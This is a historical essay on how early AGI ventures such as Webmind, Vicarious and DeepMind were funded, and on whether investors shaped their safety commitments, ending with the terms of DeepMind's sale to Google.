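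In its notice, Webmind blames only the media company and omits the second failure. Goertzel describes both in the memoir, but he too concludes that Webmind would still exist if one key backer had not pulled out. He may be right, but the money would have kept the company going for only some months in a very bad market, as he partly concedes.

Webmind never earned much, so it always depended on finding another investor, and in 2001, because of the crash, it couldn't find one. It had already come close to bankruptcy several times in 1998 and early 1999, when investors were far more generous. It had also needed the boom to exist at all. Siciliano called those years a once-in-a-generation period when "capital flowed like water", and more cautious investors would probably not have funded a thinking machine on the strength of a newspaper column.

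### Would five years of funding have been enough?

Goertzel later wished he had raised five years of funding at the start, as some chip designers do. He thought he could probably have found it in 1998 if he had known more about business. This seems optimistic, given that venture firms had already turned him down.

He also concluded that Webmind should have been more commercial. He regretted not hiring brilliant marketers, even if it had meant losing a few of his scientists, and lacking a better way to turn the AI code into products. This was nearly the opposite of his other conclusion, since a company could hardly have shielded its researchers from the market for five years while also pushing them harder to make products for it.

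Whether the wish for five years was realistic depends on how close the AI Engine was to working. Version 0.5, finished at the start of 2001, was the first in which all the parts ran together. It was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously, and too slow to run enough experiments to find the right values for its hundreds of settings, which affected one another. Goertzel called the machine three-quarters finished, but he was judging its design and code. The program was supposed to learn language by interacting with people in a small simulated world of files and data, as an infant learns from its parents, and this teaching had hardly begun.

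The team had a plausible plan for fixing the speed problem. The engine ran to 750,000 lines of code, and one of the Brazilian engineers had rewritten its most important parts in about 5,000 lines of a faster programming language. The team expected the full redesign to take three to six months, but their earlier forecasts had not been accurate. The table also includes a forecast from *Webmind*, an overview of the project written that April (Goertzel, 2001).

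| Forecast made | What it said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Evidently 1998 | Webmind would be ready for commercial use by the end of January | Rogers |
| April 1999 | Version 1.0 would come out at the end of the year | Intelligenesis |
| March 2001 | Version 1.0, able to hold intelligent conversations, was one to three years away | Goertzel and colleagues |
| April 2001 | The AI Engine had been due for completion in mid-2002 | Webmind |
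| April 2001 | The first version would take 9 to 24 months, if somebody paid for it | Goertzel |

The first two forecasts may have referred to something less ambitious than a thinking machine. Even so, the team spent the last months of 1999, when version 1.0 was due, rewriting the system's core from scratch.

Five years of funding from early 1998 would have lasted until early 2003. In March 2001 the team estimated that it would finish version 1.0 between March 2002 and March 2004, so the money might have run out first even if this forecast had been more accurate than its others. Goertzel's later projects used some of the same ideas and did not produce AGI either. The extra two years would probably still have shown whether a faster engine could learn anything.

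The amount of money may not have been the obstacle. If the $20 million figure is right, it would have covered the 45 people on the AI Engine for five years at about $89,000 each per year, and most of them worked in Brazil, where salaries were lower. But investors pay in stages, and one who compared the promises of 1999 with version 0.5 would have had an ordinary commercial reason to stop funding the company, even without a crash.

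### What Webmind said about safety

The 1999 announcement, the closing notice and Goertzel's memoir contain no safety commitment, in the sense of a promise that rules something out. Webmind may have had an internal rule that never became public, but Goertzel had good opportunities to mention it, because people were asking him about the dangers of AI while the company was still in business.

Many of those questions came from SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. Its members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, the research fellow of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that hoped to bring about such AI and make sure it turned out well for people. In October 2000, someone on the list asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. The institute's director forwarded his answer to another list in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (Atkins, 2000). Goertzel said he had no "big"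 concerns about an AI turning evil by itself, because it would not have evolved among predators and would succeed by being useful to people. He worried more about what evil people might do with it.

Goertzel included an extract from his forthcoming book, which shows that Webmind's staff had argued at length about "Webmind morality" on an internal e-mail list that also carried bug reports and beginners' programming questions. One proposal was to build in compassion by making a Webmind happier when those around it were happy. Goertzel thought a single selfish Webmind would do very well among compassionate ones, so people would soon release more of the selfish kind. He doubted that any authority could prevent this, since nobody owns the internet. The compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when refusing put them at a disadvantage, but the selfish ones could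 learn to hide their selfishness.

This was serious thinking, but it imposed no limit on the company. None of the six goals that Goertzel later listed for version 1.0 was about preventing harm. They included talking with people, learning their preferences and forecasting economic data.

In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel seemed to expect AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely, and he hoped to change Goertzel's mind or persuade him to design for the rapid case anyway. This is the clearest known attempt to get a safety measure into Webmind's work, and it came from an outside critic with no shares in the company.

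By January 2001 Goertzel had become less confident. He posted his side of these arguments on a blog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, where he guessed that AIs would end up indifferent to people, whatever values their makers gave them (Goertzel 2001). They would find one another more interesting, much as people find other people more interesting than animals. They would also copy themselves with small changes to see what worked, and his own experiments with simulated evolution suggested that the starting point of such a process matters little. Friendliness to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list". Yudkowsky asked why a friendly AI would allow its copies to become less friendly. Goertzel accepted that the first AIs able to copy themselves would probably be careful about this, but doubted that the ninety-ninth generation would.

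If Goertzel was right, building compassion into the first Webminds would protect people only for a while. Yet he did not conclude that the work should slow down, and in April he still planned to teach the program to rewrite its own code within a couple of years of the first version. He expected reaching superhuman intelligence to take years rather than minutes, and none of the four steps he listed toward it was a safety test. When another correspondent suggested that he was talking about the end of the human race, he replied "Not necessarily" and said that the qualities he valued most, such as love and creativity, could flourish in other forms of life.

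Goertzel continued to work on the problem after Webmind closed. He praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years", but did not accept its main proposal, to make friendliness the AI's highest goal. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a draft about his next system, describes how an AI might make a small mistake while modifying itself and become slightly worse at judging what is friendly. It would then use that poorer judgement to guide the next change, and so on. Goertzel thought frequent contact with friendly people might prevent this decline, but he couldn't promise that it would.

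In an essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) added a second objection. He believed that minds naturally put abstract values at the top, so a goal as specific as kindness to humans would not stay there for long. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, answered that goals mostly concern things at a middle level of abstraction, and that programmers could keep even a very abstract goal stable with feedback as simple as a yes/no button. Neither had a system to test these ideas on, and Goertzel called his own "highly speculative".

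### What was left for investors to decide

Webmind made no safety commitments, so its history can't show whether such commitments weaken around a funding round. There is also no evidence that investors kept it from making any. In his memoir, Goertzel complains freely about money but doesn't mention an investor raising the subject of safety. His own opinions are a simpler explanation, because he expected AI to develop slowly and mostly for the good and so had little reason to bind his company. Those opinions had begun to change by January 2001, while Webmind was still paying its staff, so the change probably had more to do with his arguments with Yudkowsky than with the loss of his investors.

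The investors did have power over whether the work continued. If the AI Engine had been dangerous, a cancelled payment would have disrupted the work for reasons unrelated to the danger. It would not have stopped the work completely, because a handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians carried on without pay. Goertzel wrote that if no new investor appeared, they might finish the program in their spare time and "unleash it upon the Net in a non-commercial way". Investors who hoped to sell the AI Engine would have had a strong reason to object to that.

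## Who paid for AGI research after the dot-com crash?

After 2001, the money for AGI research came mainly from founders' own fortunes, customers who wanted more ordinary software, and donors. Venture funds returned around 2010, when they invested in a company called Vicarious alongside several billionaires. Most of these ventures lasted much longer than Webmind had. But long-term funding seems to have paid for safety work mainly where the people spending it already thought safety was the problem.

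### Contracts and private fortunes

In June 2001, less than three months after Webmind closed, Goertzel was looking for investors again. In *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001), an e-mail to the SL4 list, he asked for anything from $1,000 to $1 million. The new company would sell biologists software for analysing gene data and spend the profits on what he called real AI. With $100,000 he could pay six Brazilian engineers for six months, taking no salary himself. With $1 million, he expected revenue of $20 million to $80 million or more in 2003, a forecast no more cautious than Webmind's.

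Anyone who preferred to donate could give to a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute. Goertzel's first enquiries suggested that a startup would be much easier to fund than pure research, so he focused on the startup. The e-mail includes a long list of questions an investor might ask. One is about how the company would lead to real AI, but none are about whether real AI would be safe. Goertzel had been arguing about the dangers for months by then, but perhaps he saw no reason to raise them in a pitch.

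The biology business became a company called Biomind, while Novamente carried on the AI work. Novamente's customers paid for particular jobs, such as animated pets that could learn tricks in virtual worlds. Because they received software rather than shares, they had no reason to push for a sale or public offering of the company. But they paid only for what they ordered, so the engineers had to fit their AGI research around the orders.

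In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues released part of the code as OpenCog. The Singularity Institute helped start the project, Google paid students to work on it over the summer, and a grant in Hong Kong later supported a small team. Despite the institute's support, Goertzel published an essay in 2010 rejecting what he called its "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless someone had proved it friendly. Because anyone could copy the released code, the developers could not commit to withholding it as a safety measure. In 2017 SingularityNET, another of Goertzel's ventures, raised about $36 million by selling cryptocurrency tokens, and it later supported OpenCog's successor.

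Cycorp relied on contracts for much longer. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, began the Cyc project in 1984 at a Texas research consortium of American technology companies. He wanted to give a machine common sense by having people enter it one fact at a time, for example that a person who has died stops buying things. The project became a separate company in 1994. It took no venture capital and sold its work to large companies and government agencies, including military and intelligence agencies.

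Lenat argued that a machine that reasoned from explicit facts could explain its conclusions, which would make it easier to trust than a neural network. This claim about the design didn't commit Cycorp to anything. Cycorp would have lost some of its best customers if it had promised to refuse military work. Lenat worked on Cyc for almost forty years, until he died in 2023, which is longer than any venture fund could have waited.

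Peter Voss started Adaptive A.I. in 2001 with money he had made in business software and some from private investors. Towards the end of the decade he turned its technology into a product that answered phone calls for companies, and this commercial business became the company's focus. He eventually left to start another AGI company. Voss thought greater intelligence would tend to make both machines and people behave better. A founder who believes this has little reason to commit his company to safety restrictions, regardless of who funds it.

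Jeff Hawkins had more freedom than any of them because he largely funded his company himself. He had created the PalmPilot, a very successful pocket computer of the 1990s, and in 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. Numenta tried to work out how the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles perception and reasoning, learns about the world, and to write software on the same principles. It sold a program that detected unusual behaviour in computer servers but never depended on the sales, and its brain-based research has since moved into a nonprofit.

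Hawkins could have spent as much as he liked on safety, but he thought the worst fears about AI were mistaken. In a 2021 book he argued that a machine modelled on the neocortex would have no drives of its own unless somebody built them in. He accepted that people might misuse such a machine, but argued that it would not threaten humanity's existence by itself.

### When did the Singularity Institute change its aim?

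The Singularity Institute is the clearest case of outside money paying for work on the dangers of AI, although its original goal, according to its website, was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who also supplied the first funding. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

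LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations, dates the institute's focus on risk to 2005, but Yudkowsky's thinking had changed well before that. In 2000 he was already urging Goertzel to prepare for a very rapid rise in machine intelligence, and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*. He had once assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, so the best plan was to build one quickly. If that assumption was wrong, building one quickly was the most dangerous thing he could do. He later described the assumption as a serious mistake that he had been slow to correct.

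Even so, the institute kept its goal of building AI for a long time. In 2011 its representatives told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that they were still laying the groundwork for a project to build a friendly AI, which might one day cost several million dollars a year. They added that they had no immediate plans for more funding. That was an unusual thing to tell an organisation that recommends charities to donors, and few startup founders could say it to an investor.

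Two years later the institute cut back its public outreach to concentrate on mathematical research, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI, which the Atkinses had funded to speed AI up, now considers human extinction the default outcome and campaigns to halt all AI development until somebody has solved the alignment problem.

There is no sign that the Atkinses asked for the first of these changes or resisted it. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names the Thiel Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, among its major donors. But Peter Thiel began giving around 2006 and Tallinn a few years later, when Yudkowsky's worries were already well known, so the two donors did not cause those worries, though their money helped an organisation that shared them survive.

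Donors may have had more to do with the change in 2013. In 2012, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique explaining why he would not recommend the institute. Timelines Wiki gives Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director from 2011 to 2015, much of the credit for making it more professional and improving its reputation with donors. The move towards research also happened under him. This timing is consistent with donor influence, but it doesn't show that donors asked for mathematics.

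Donations made such a complete reversal possible. The donors had no financial return to lose when the institute decided that nobody should build its original product, whereas investors in a company that reached the same conclusion could have lost their entire investment.

### Vicarious and its wealthy backers

Dileep George left Numenta and founded Vicarious in 2010 with Scott Phoenix. Phoenix had been an entrepreneur-in-residence at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm, according to High (2016) in *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*. Founders Fund led Vicarious's first institutional round. Good Ventures, an organisation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led a $15 million round in August 2012. Moskovitz also joined the board, according to The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012).

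Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Samsung, the robot maker ABB and several more venture firms also invested in Vicarious. The company eventually raised about $250 million, more than ten times what Webmind reportedly raised.

Some of this money was unusual. Weiss's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that Musk said in June 2014 he had invested in Vicarious and DeepMind to "keep an eye on what's going on", not to make a return. Phoenix said in the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* (2015) that most venture capitalists funded startups for only twelve months at a time, whereas Vicarious could plan for ten years or more. He thought this was also better than academia, where researchers had to publish within about nine months of winning a grant.

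But Vicarious still had to raise money repeatedly. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz recalled seeing many funding rounds as a director. Each round required someone to get excited about the story, along with "smaller performance milestones along the way". One milestone came in 2013, when the company announced that its software could read captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out. It published the research in *Science* four years later.

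Moskovitz wrote that Vicarious was a pure laboratory for most of its life and then tried robotics. It developed software that let robots do assembly and packaging work in factories and warehouses. This brought in a little revenue, which made investors value the company less. Moskovitz doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that investors can imagine almost any future for a laboratory that sells nothing, while they can compare one that has a few customers with other robotics firms. Webmind's managers had thought that they needed products to attract money, but having a product apparently made it harder for Vicarious to raise money.

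### What Vicarious said about safety

Phoenix's early comments about the dangers of AI were relaxed. In the World Economic Forum interview, he said it was good that scientists studied these possible dangers, as they did asteroids that might hit the earth, but he thought AI was getting too much of the concern. Around the end of 2017 he told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, that ordinary people shouldn't spend much time worrying about robots taking over, because no robot could yet make a sandwich. He attributed Musk's warnings to Musk's habit of thinking very far ahead.

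Vicarious's *Our Principles* (2020) was much more serious. It listed human extinction among the possible consequences of AGI and explained that a machine's goals might conflict with human values. The company promised to deploy only systems that people could interpret and that had strict checks. It also expected brain-like programs to be easier to understand and align, an argument somewhat like Hawkins's.

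Vicarious's strongest promise was clearly a safety commitment. If the company or anyone else was on track to build a dangerous AGI within a few years, Vicarious would stop working directly on AGI and put those resources into making sure that people deployed it safely. According to a footnote, Vicarious had made a similar pact with DeepMind when both companies were young, but the terms are not public.

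Vicarious's language became stricter as it raised more money, which is the opposite of what Aguirre's account of mission drift would suggest. But the company was not close to AGI in 2020, so it gave up little by promising to stop if somebody else got close. The principles also did not name anyone to judge when AGI was a few years away.

### Did the company's legal form ever constrain a decision?

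There is no known case of investor pressure shaping an early AGI company's safety commitments. Phoenix told Knowledge at Wharton that an ordinary company is accountable only for maximising its shareholders' wealth. He said he and George had chosen a different form so that the board and shareholders would hold Vicarious to its purpose of spreading the benefits of AI widely. High's article describes this as a decision to put social good ahead of investors' returns.

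Vicarious was a flexible purpose corporation, a California form that let a company adopt a social purpose alongside profit. The law firm Adler & Colvin explains in *Goodbye Flexible Purpose Corporation, Hello Social Purpose Corporation* (2014) that directors could consider this purpose but did not have to, and that the company did not have to measure its performance against any outside standard. The form became available in January 2012, so Vicarious must have adopted it at least a year after it began, although Phoenix recalled making the choice "when we incorporated ourselves".

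The California Legislature (2014) passed a bill that renamed the flexible purpose corporation the social purpose corporation and required directors to consider the company's purpose. Older companies could switch to the new form by amending their articles. Vicarious described itself as a social purpose corporation in 2020, but TrademarkDir's *VICARIOUS Trademark* lists a 2021 trademark application under the name "Vicarious FPC, Inc.", which uses the old form's initials. The company may have switched without changing its name. This probably made little difference, because the bill also applied the new provisions to older companies that didn't switch.

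Directors can meet a duty to consider something by considering it and then deciding against it. If they fail to do even that, shareholders may sue on the company's behalf under the section reproduced in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), but nobody else can. Another provision, in LegalFina's *Section § 2700*, makes directors responsible only to the corporation and its shareholders, so a member of the public who feared AGI would have had no case. The right to enforce the purpose belonged to the investors and any founders and employees who held shares, all of whom stood to gain from a profitable sale.

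Vicarious's corporate form might have mattered when the company turned to robotics or when it sold itself. But its stated mission was "helping humanity thrive", which almost any decision about useful robots would fit. The directors may have discussed safety in private, particularly since Moskovitz later became one of the largest funders of AI safety research. He has written that it's generally "pretty tough" to establish what difference a board member made.

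In 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics software company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, agreed to buy Vicarious. Phoenix and a team of engineers joined Intrinsic, while George took a smaller group to DeepMind. ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022) notes that the price is not public, so it's unclear whether the investors got their $250 million back. The sale came twelve years after the company's founding and ten years after the round that Good Ventures led, about as long as an ordinary venture fund lasts with the usual extensions.

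*Mission momentum*, Intrinsic's announcement of the deal, is about making industrial robots easier to use and does not mention the promise not to race. That promise had applied only to Vicarious, and George's group now worked for one of the few laboratories that could plausibly join such a race. Phoenix left after about a year and later joined a venture firm. Alphabet moved Intrinsic into Google in 2026, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

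### What did patient money buy?

| Venture | Who paid | What they received | Position on safety | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycorp | Government agencies and companies | Custom software | Explicit reasoning is easier to trust | Outlived its founder, who died in 2023 |
| Novamente and OpenCog | Customers, small grants, later token buyers | Software or tokens | Founder rejected the strongest warnings | An open-source successor continues the work |
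| Adaptive A.I. | Voss and private investors | Shares | Founder expected AGI to be beneficial | Became a call-automation business |
| Numenta | Mainly Hawkins | Ownership | Brain-like AI is no threat to human existence | Brain research moved to a nonprofit |
| Singularity Institute | Donors | Nothing they could sell | Danger became its main subject | Still active, as MIRI |
| Vicarious | Billionaires, venture funds and strategic investors | Shares and, for Moskovitz, a board seat | Promised to stop before a race | Sold to Alphabet's Intrinsic in 2022 |

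All of these ventures lasted longer than Webmind's three and a half years. The two that relied most on outside shareholders, Adaptive A.I. and Vicarious, either became ordinary businesses or sold themselves to one. Those funded by contracts, donations or a founder's fortune mostly kept their original research going in some form, although customers could also be demanding, as Novamente's engineers knew. This pattern roughly fits Aguirre's explanation, but six ventures are too few to prove much, and they also differed in their technology and in how much money they needed.

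Founders who did not answer to investors could follow their own opinions about safety. Cycorp and Numenta operated for decades with no fund manager waiting for an exit, but they did little safety work, and neither is known for making a binding safety promise. Their founders believed their designs were already reasonably safe. The Singularity Institute did the most safety work because Yudkowsky had become convinced of the danger, and its donors let him act on that belief.

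Most of these ventures also became rather obscure, partly because they bet on hand-written knowledge or models of the brain while the field moved to large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Their funding also held them back, since contract income and one person's savings can support a few dozen researchers for a long time but can't easily pay for the computing power that large networks came to need. As a result, nobody found out what these companies would do with a powerful system. Vicarious's promise to stop is the best example, because the company sold itself before it had to decide whether that time had come.

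The record probably overstates how often these ventures survived. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only active projects, and a venture that failed early was unlikely to leave a website, a lawsuit or a memoir. Even Goertzel, who wrote about almost everything he did, left only a few traces of the Real AI Institute. Someone who spent their savings on AGI research in 2003 and gave up two years later may have left none.

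## What did DeepMind's first investors want, and why did it sell to Google?

Peter Thiel, who supplied most of DeepMind's first money, wanted new technology to arrive sooner. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn invested later because they feared AI and wanted to watch it or have some say over it. When the research became expensive, none of them paid for DeepMind to stay independent, and in January 2014 its founders sold it to Google. As part of the deal, Google accepted a ban on military use and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The founders probably won these terms themselves, when two very rich companies both wanted their laboratory.

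### A company with nothing to sell

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy who had designed a hit video game as a teenager. In 1998 he started his own game studio, Elixir, which spent years on an enormous political simulation, released a cut-down version to lukewarm reviews and closed in 2005. He then did a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had been friends with Hassabis since school.

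DeepMind's founders planned to build AGI by imitating the brain's general methods of learning, without copying its wiring or writing out rules by hand as Cycorp did. They had no product to sell yet, so they needed an investor who already believed in AGI. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article by Hodson that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, describes how Hassabis looked for one. He spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference near San Francisco funded by Thiel, who had made a fortune from PayPal and Facebook. Hassabis gave a rather dry talk there on neuroscience and AGI in August 2010, but he mainly needed a minute with Thiel.

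Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to a *Book Review* on the Millicosm blog. Hassabis later went to a party at Thiel's house. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that he told Thiel there that the best chess players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value. DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The founders officially set up the company that November and rented an attic in Bloomsbury.

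At the same conference a year earlier, Thiel had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, taking too long to come. He thought the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. So 70% of DeepMind's first funding came from someone who thought AGI might arrive too late. He may also have cared about safety, but it was evidently not his reason for investing.

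Thiel made one explicit demand, that DeepMind move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis recalled in a talk quoted in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought the region's power was "sort of mythical". The founders talked him out of it. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he wanted to stay in London mainly because it had talented people whom American companies were overlooking, and that he expected to have the field to himself for four or five years. The episode shows that the founders could refuse their largest investor when they had only a plan to show him, though this demand didn't concern safety.

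### What did Musk and Tallinn want?

Musk became interested in 2012, when he gave Hassabis a tour of his rocket company, SpaceX. Musk said he hoped to protect humanity from disasters on Earth by settling people on Mars. Hassabis replied that this would work only if AI did not follow them there. According to Metz and colleagues, the remark astonished Musk, who invested in DeepMind soon afterwards to learn more about the technology.

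Musk gave much the same explanation in the 2014 television interview where he talked of keeping an eye on AI. He called some possible outcomes "scary" and added that "we should try to make sure the outcomes are good, not bad" (Shen, 2017). He did not explain how his shares would help ensure good outcomes, and a small shareholder can learn a lot about a company but usually can't do much to change what it does. He was also speaking after the sale, when he had already fallen out with Google's co-founder Larry Page over AI, so he may have remembered his motives as more protective than they were.

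Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, had thought about this in more detail. He read Yudkowsky's writing around 2009, met him and could not find a flaw in his argument. He began giving money to people who worked on the danger and buying small stakes in companies that might create it. In *Pausing the AI Revolution*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled having to walk up to Hassabis at a conference to start the conversation. He said he had invested in research companies like DeepMind to have some influence over what happened inside them, "not to make money".

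Tallinn recognised that money from a worried investor pays for the same research as anybody else's. He tried to put in "just enough to have a voice" and never to become the majority investor. He also said, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". That makes sense if a company raises a fixed sum, since every pound from Tallinn then replaces a pound from someone indifferent to safety. If the company takes all the money it can get, his investment speeds it up.

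Tallinn's investment fund did not take part in DeepMind's first round, but it joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company. Tallinn has corrected accounts that name him and Thiel together as DeepMind's initial funders. He did have a voice in the company, because he served for a time as a director.

His pitch to founders was that he was investing his own money and did not "have a boss", so he could walk away from a profit if he thought that would do good. He promised to side with them if they felt uneasy about something. For example, he said he would not push them into a defence contract.

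### Who owned DeepMind when it was sold?

DeepMind's annual return, a form that British companies file with a public register, lists its shareholders at the time of the sale. Pulse published the main holdings. The last column shows what each would have been worth at a price of $600 million, ignoring any share options.

| Shareholder | Shares | Portion of the company | Value at $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
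| Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Musk, through a trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| Everyone else, including Tallinn's fund | 6,358,011 | 38.8% | $233 million |
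| Total | 16,406,358 | 100% | $600 million |

Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than any one of the three founders. Together the founders held more than the fund, with 5,039,683 shares, or about 31%, although Pulse's article claims the opposite. A DeepMind spokesperson said the founders always had a majority on the board, where Luke Nosek, another PayPal veteran, represented Founders Fund. This was an unusually good position for founders who had taken so much outside money.

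Musk and Tallinn, the two investors known to have joined because of the dangers of AI, together held roughly 4% of DeepMind, too little to force a decision. Some of the unnamed shareholders may have shared their fears, but the largest outside owner by far was a venture fund that needed an exit.

### Why did Hassabis want to stop raising money?

By late 2012 Thiel was unwilling to invest more. He thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a *Book review* on the LessWrong forum of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The reviewer understands the complaint about price but finds the other bizarre, since very few people took AGI seriously in 2012. But Thiel liked ideas that other investors had dismissed, and neural networks had just become fashionable. That year Hinton's laboratory in Toronto had built AlexNet, a program that recognised what was in a photograph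 far better than its rivals did, and large companies had begun competing for people who understood neural networks.

The complaint about price follows from how venture funds make money. Hodson reports that Thiel and other early investors earned a 5,000% return when Google bought the company, or about 51 times their money in a little over three years. Someone who had paid ten times as much per share would have made about five times their money. That is still an excellent result over such a short time, but nobody in 2012 could have known a buyer would appear so soon.

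The same competition for researchers raised the salaries DeepMind had to pay. It had little hope of raising large sums from London's venture funds, so Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for money in California, and he hated doing it. According to both reviewers' summaries of Mallaby's account, his weariness with fundraising was a large part of why he accepted a sale, even though he had no great wish to work for Google.

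Hodson disagrees that DeepMind needed to sell. He says it had plenty of cash, and that Hassabis had sketched out a business that would pay for the research by designing games. Both accounts could be right, since a company can have enough cash for the next year and still not know how it will fund the next ten. There were also reasons to doubt the games plan. Hassabis had already run a games studio that failed, and Webmind had tried to pay for AGI research with products and ended up with two businesses competing for the same money.

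How long DeepMind could have lasted on its own depends on how large its founders wanted it to become. It had fewer than 100 staff when Google bought it, and perhaps it could have stayed that size for years. It lost £54.3 million in 2015, mostly on pay, and £282 million in 2017. Google's money had allowed it to expand by then, so these losses don't show what an independent DeepMind would have spent. But the 2017 loss alone was more than Vicarious raised in its lifetime.

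### The rival offers in 2013

The fullest history of the sale is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on his critics, including Suleyman, who had since fallen out with him. Hassabis and Suleyman both had reason to remember the safety terms as hard-won, and each may have emphasized his own part in winning them.

Google's interest seems to have begun when Musk boasted to Page about owning part of DeepMind. If so, Musk, who had invested to keep an eye on AI, helped bring in a buyer he did not want. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes an argument in which Page said that machines surpassing people one day would simply be the next stage of evolution. Page accused Musk of favouring his own species, and Musk agreed that he did. When Musk heard about Google's plan to buy DeepMind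 at the end of 2013, he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", according to Fortune (2023).

Musk and Nosek then tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind themselves. The LessWrong reviewer writes that DeepMind rejected Musk's bid in favour of Google's, but Business Insider reports that the attempt never reached DeepMind's board. That would be odd if the offer was serious, because Nosek sat on the board. A likely explanation is that they talked to Hassabis but never had the money ready. It was unclear whether Musk could raise enough without Thiel.

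Facebook was the more serious rival. It offered the founders more money than Google did, but Hassabis was not impressed by Mark Zuckerberg, who seemed to consider AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google's main attraction was its research budget. Hassabis believed the company would supply the computing power he needed, and the LessWrong reviewer thinks he chose Google mostly for that reason.

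During the negotiations, Suleyman also bluffed about DeepMind's support from billionaires. The bluff was useful because a buyer will concede more if it thinks the sellers can walk away. In fact, Thiel had stopped investing and Musk was still looking for money, so DeepMind got some benefit from having famous backers even when they weren't offering funding.

The founders won two main safety terms. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and it would establish an ethics and safety board. Both are safety commitments in the strict sense, if the board had the power to stop something. Hodson writes that it did, citing a person familiar with the deal. According to that person, senior London barristers drew up a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which put any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control. Another source told Hodson that all three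 founders sat on the board. But the contract has never become public, and Hodson's description of the board's powers rests on one anonymous person who admired the contract.

The public learned of the ethics board from a leak on the day of the sale. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, attributed the news to two people who knew about the deal and called the step unusual. A public promise is somewhat harder to drop, so the leak may have strengthened this one slightly.

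Reports of the price vary. Efrati put it at more than $500 million, while Fortune (2023) and Business Insider later reported $500 million. Hodson and Pulse give $600 million, and The Guardian reported £400 million (about $660 million at the time). None of these reports explains the difference, which may come from how people counted payments that depended on staff staying at the company.

### Who gave up money for the safety terms?

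Tallinn, one of the shareholders who sold DeepMind, told The Guardian three years later that Google's offer had not been the best in purely financial terms. He said DeepMind chose it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee the company's future work. He added that giving control over powerful AI "to the highest bidder" was unlikely to lead to the best possible world.

If Facebook meant its extra money for the founders personally, as rewards for joining, then only the founders gave up money for the safety terms. If Facebook was offering a higher price for every share, as the LessWrong reviewer seems to imply, then Founders Fund and the other investors also accepted less than they could have had. That would be stronger evidence that investors can put safety ahead of returns, but even then they would only have gone along with the founders' choice of buyer. Nobody has described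 an investor using a veto or a board seat to insist on the terms.

The early investors also had little reason to resist the terms. The ban on military use limited what Google could do after they had sold their shares. It could have reduced the price, but Google still paid them about 51 times what they had put in. The ban would have cost them much more if DeepMind had remained independent and been short of revenue, because they would have owned a company that had to turn down defence contracts.

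### Did safety-minded money make the terms possible?

The founders' bargaining power seems to explain most of what happened. They had two rich bidders, a majority on the board and a small team of researchers who would have been very hard to replace. They also wanted safety terms in the deal. Suleyman pressed hardest for Google to set up an ethics and safety board. Hassabis had been worried about AI before Musk invested, and he was the one who warned Musk about it on the tour of SpaceX.

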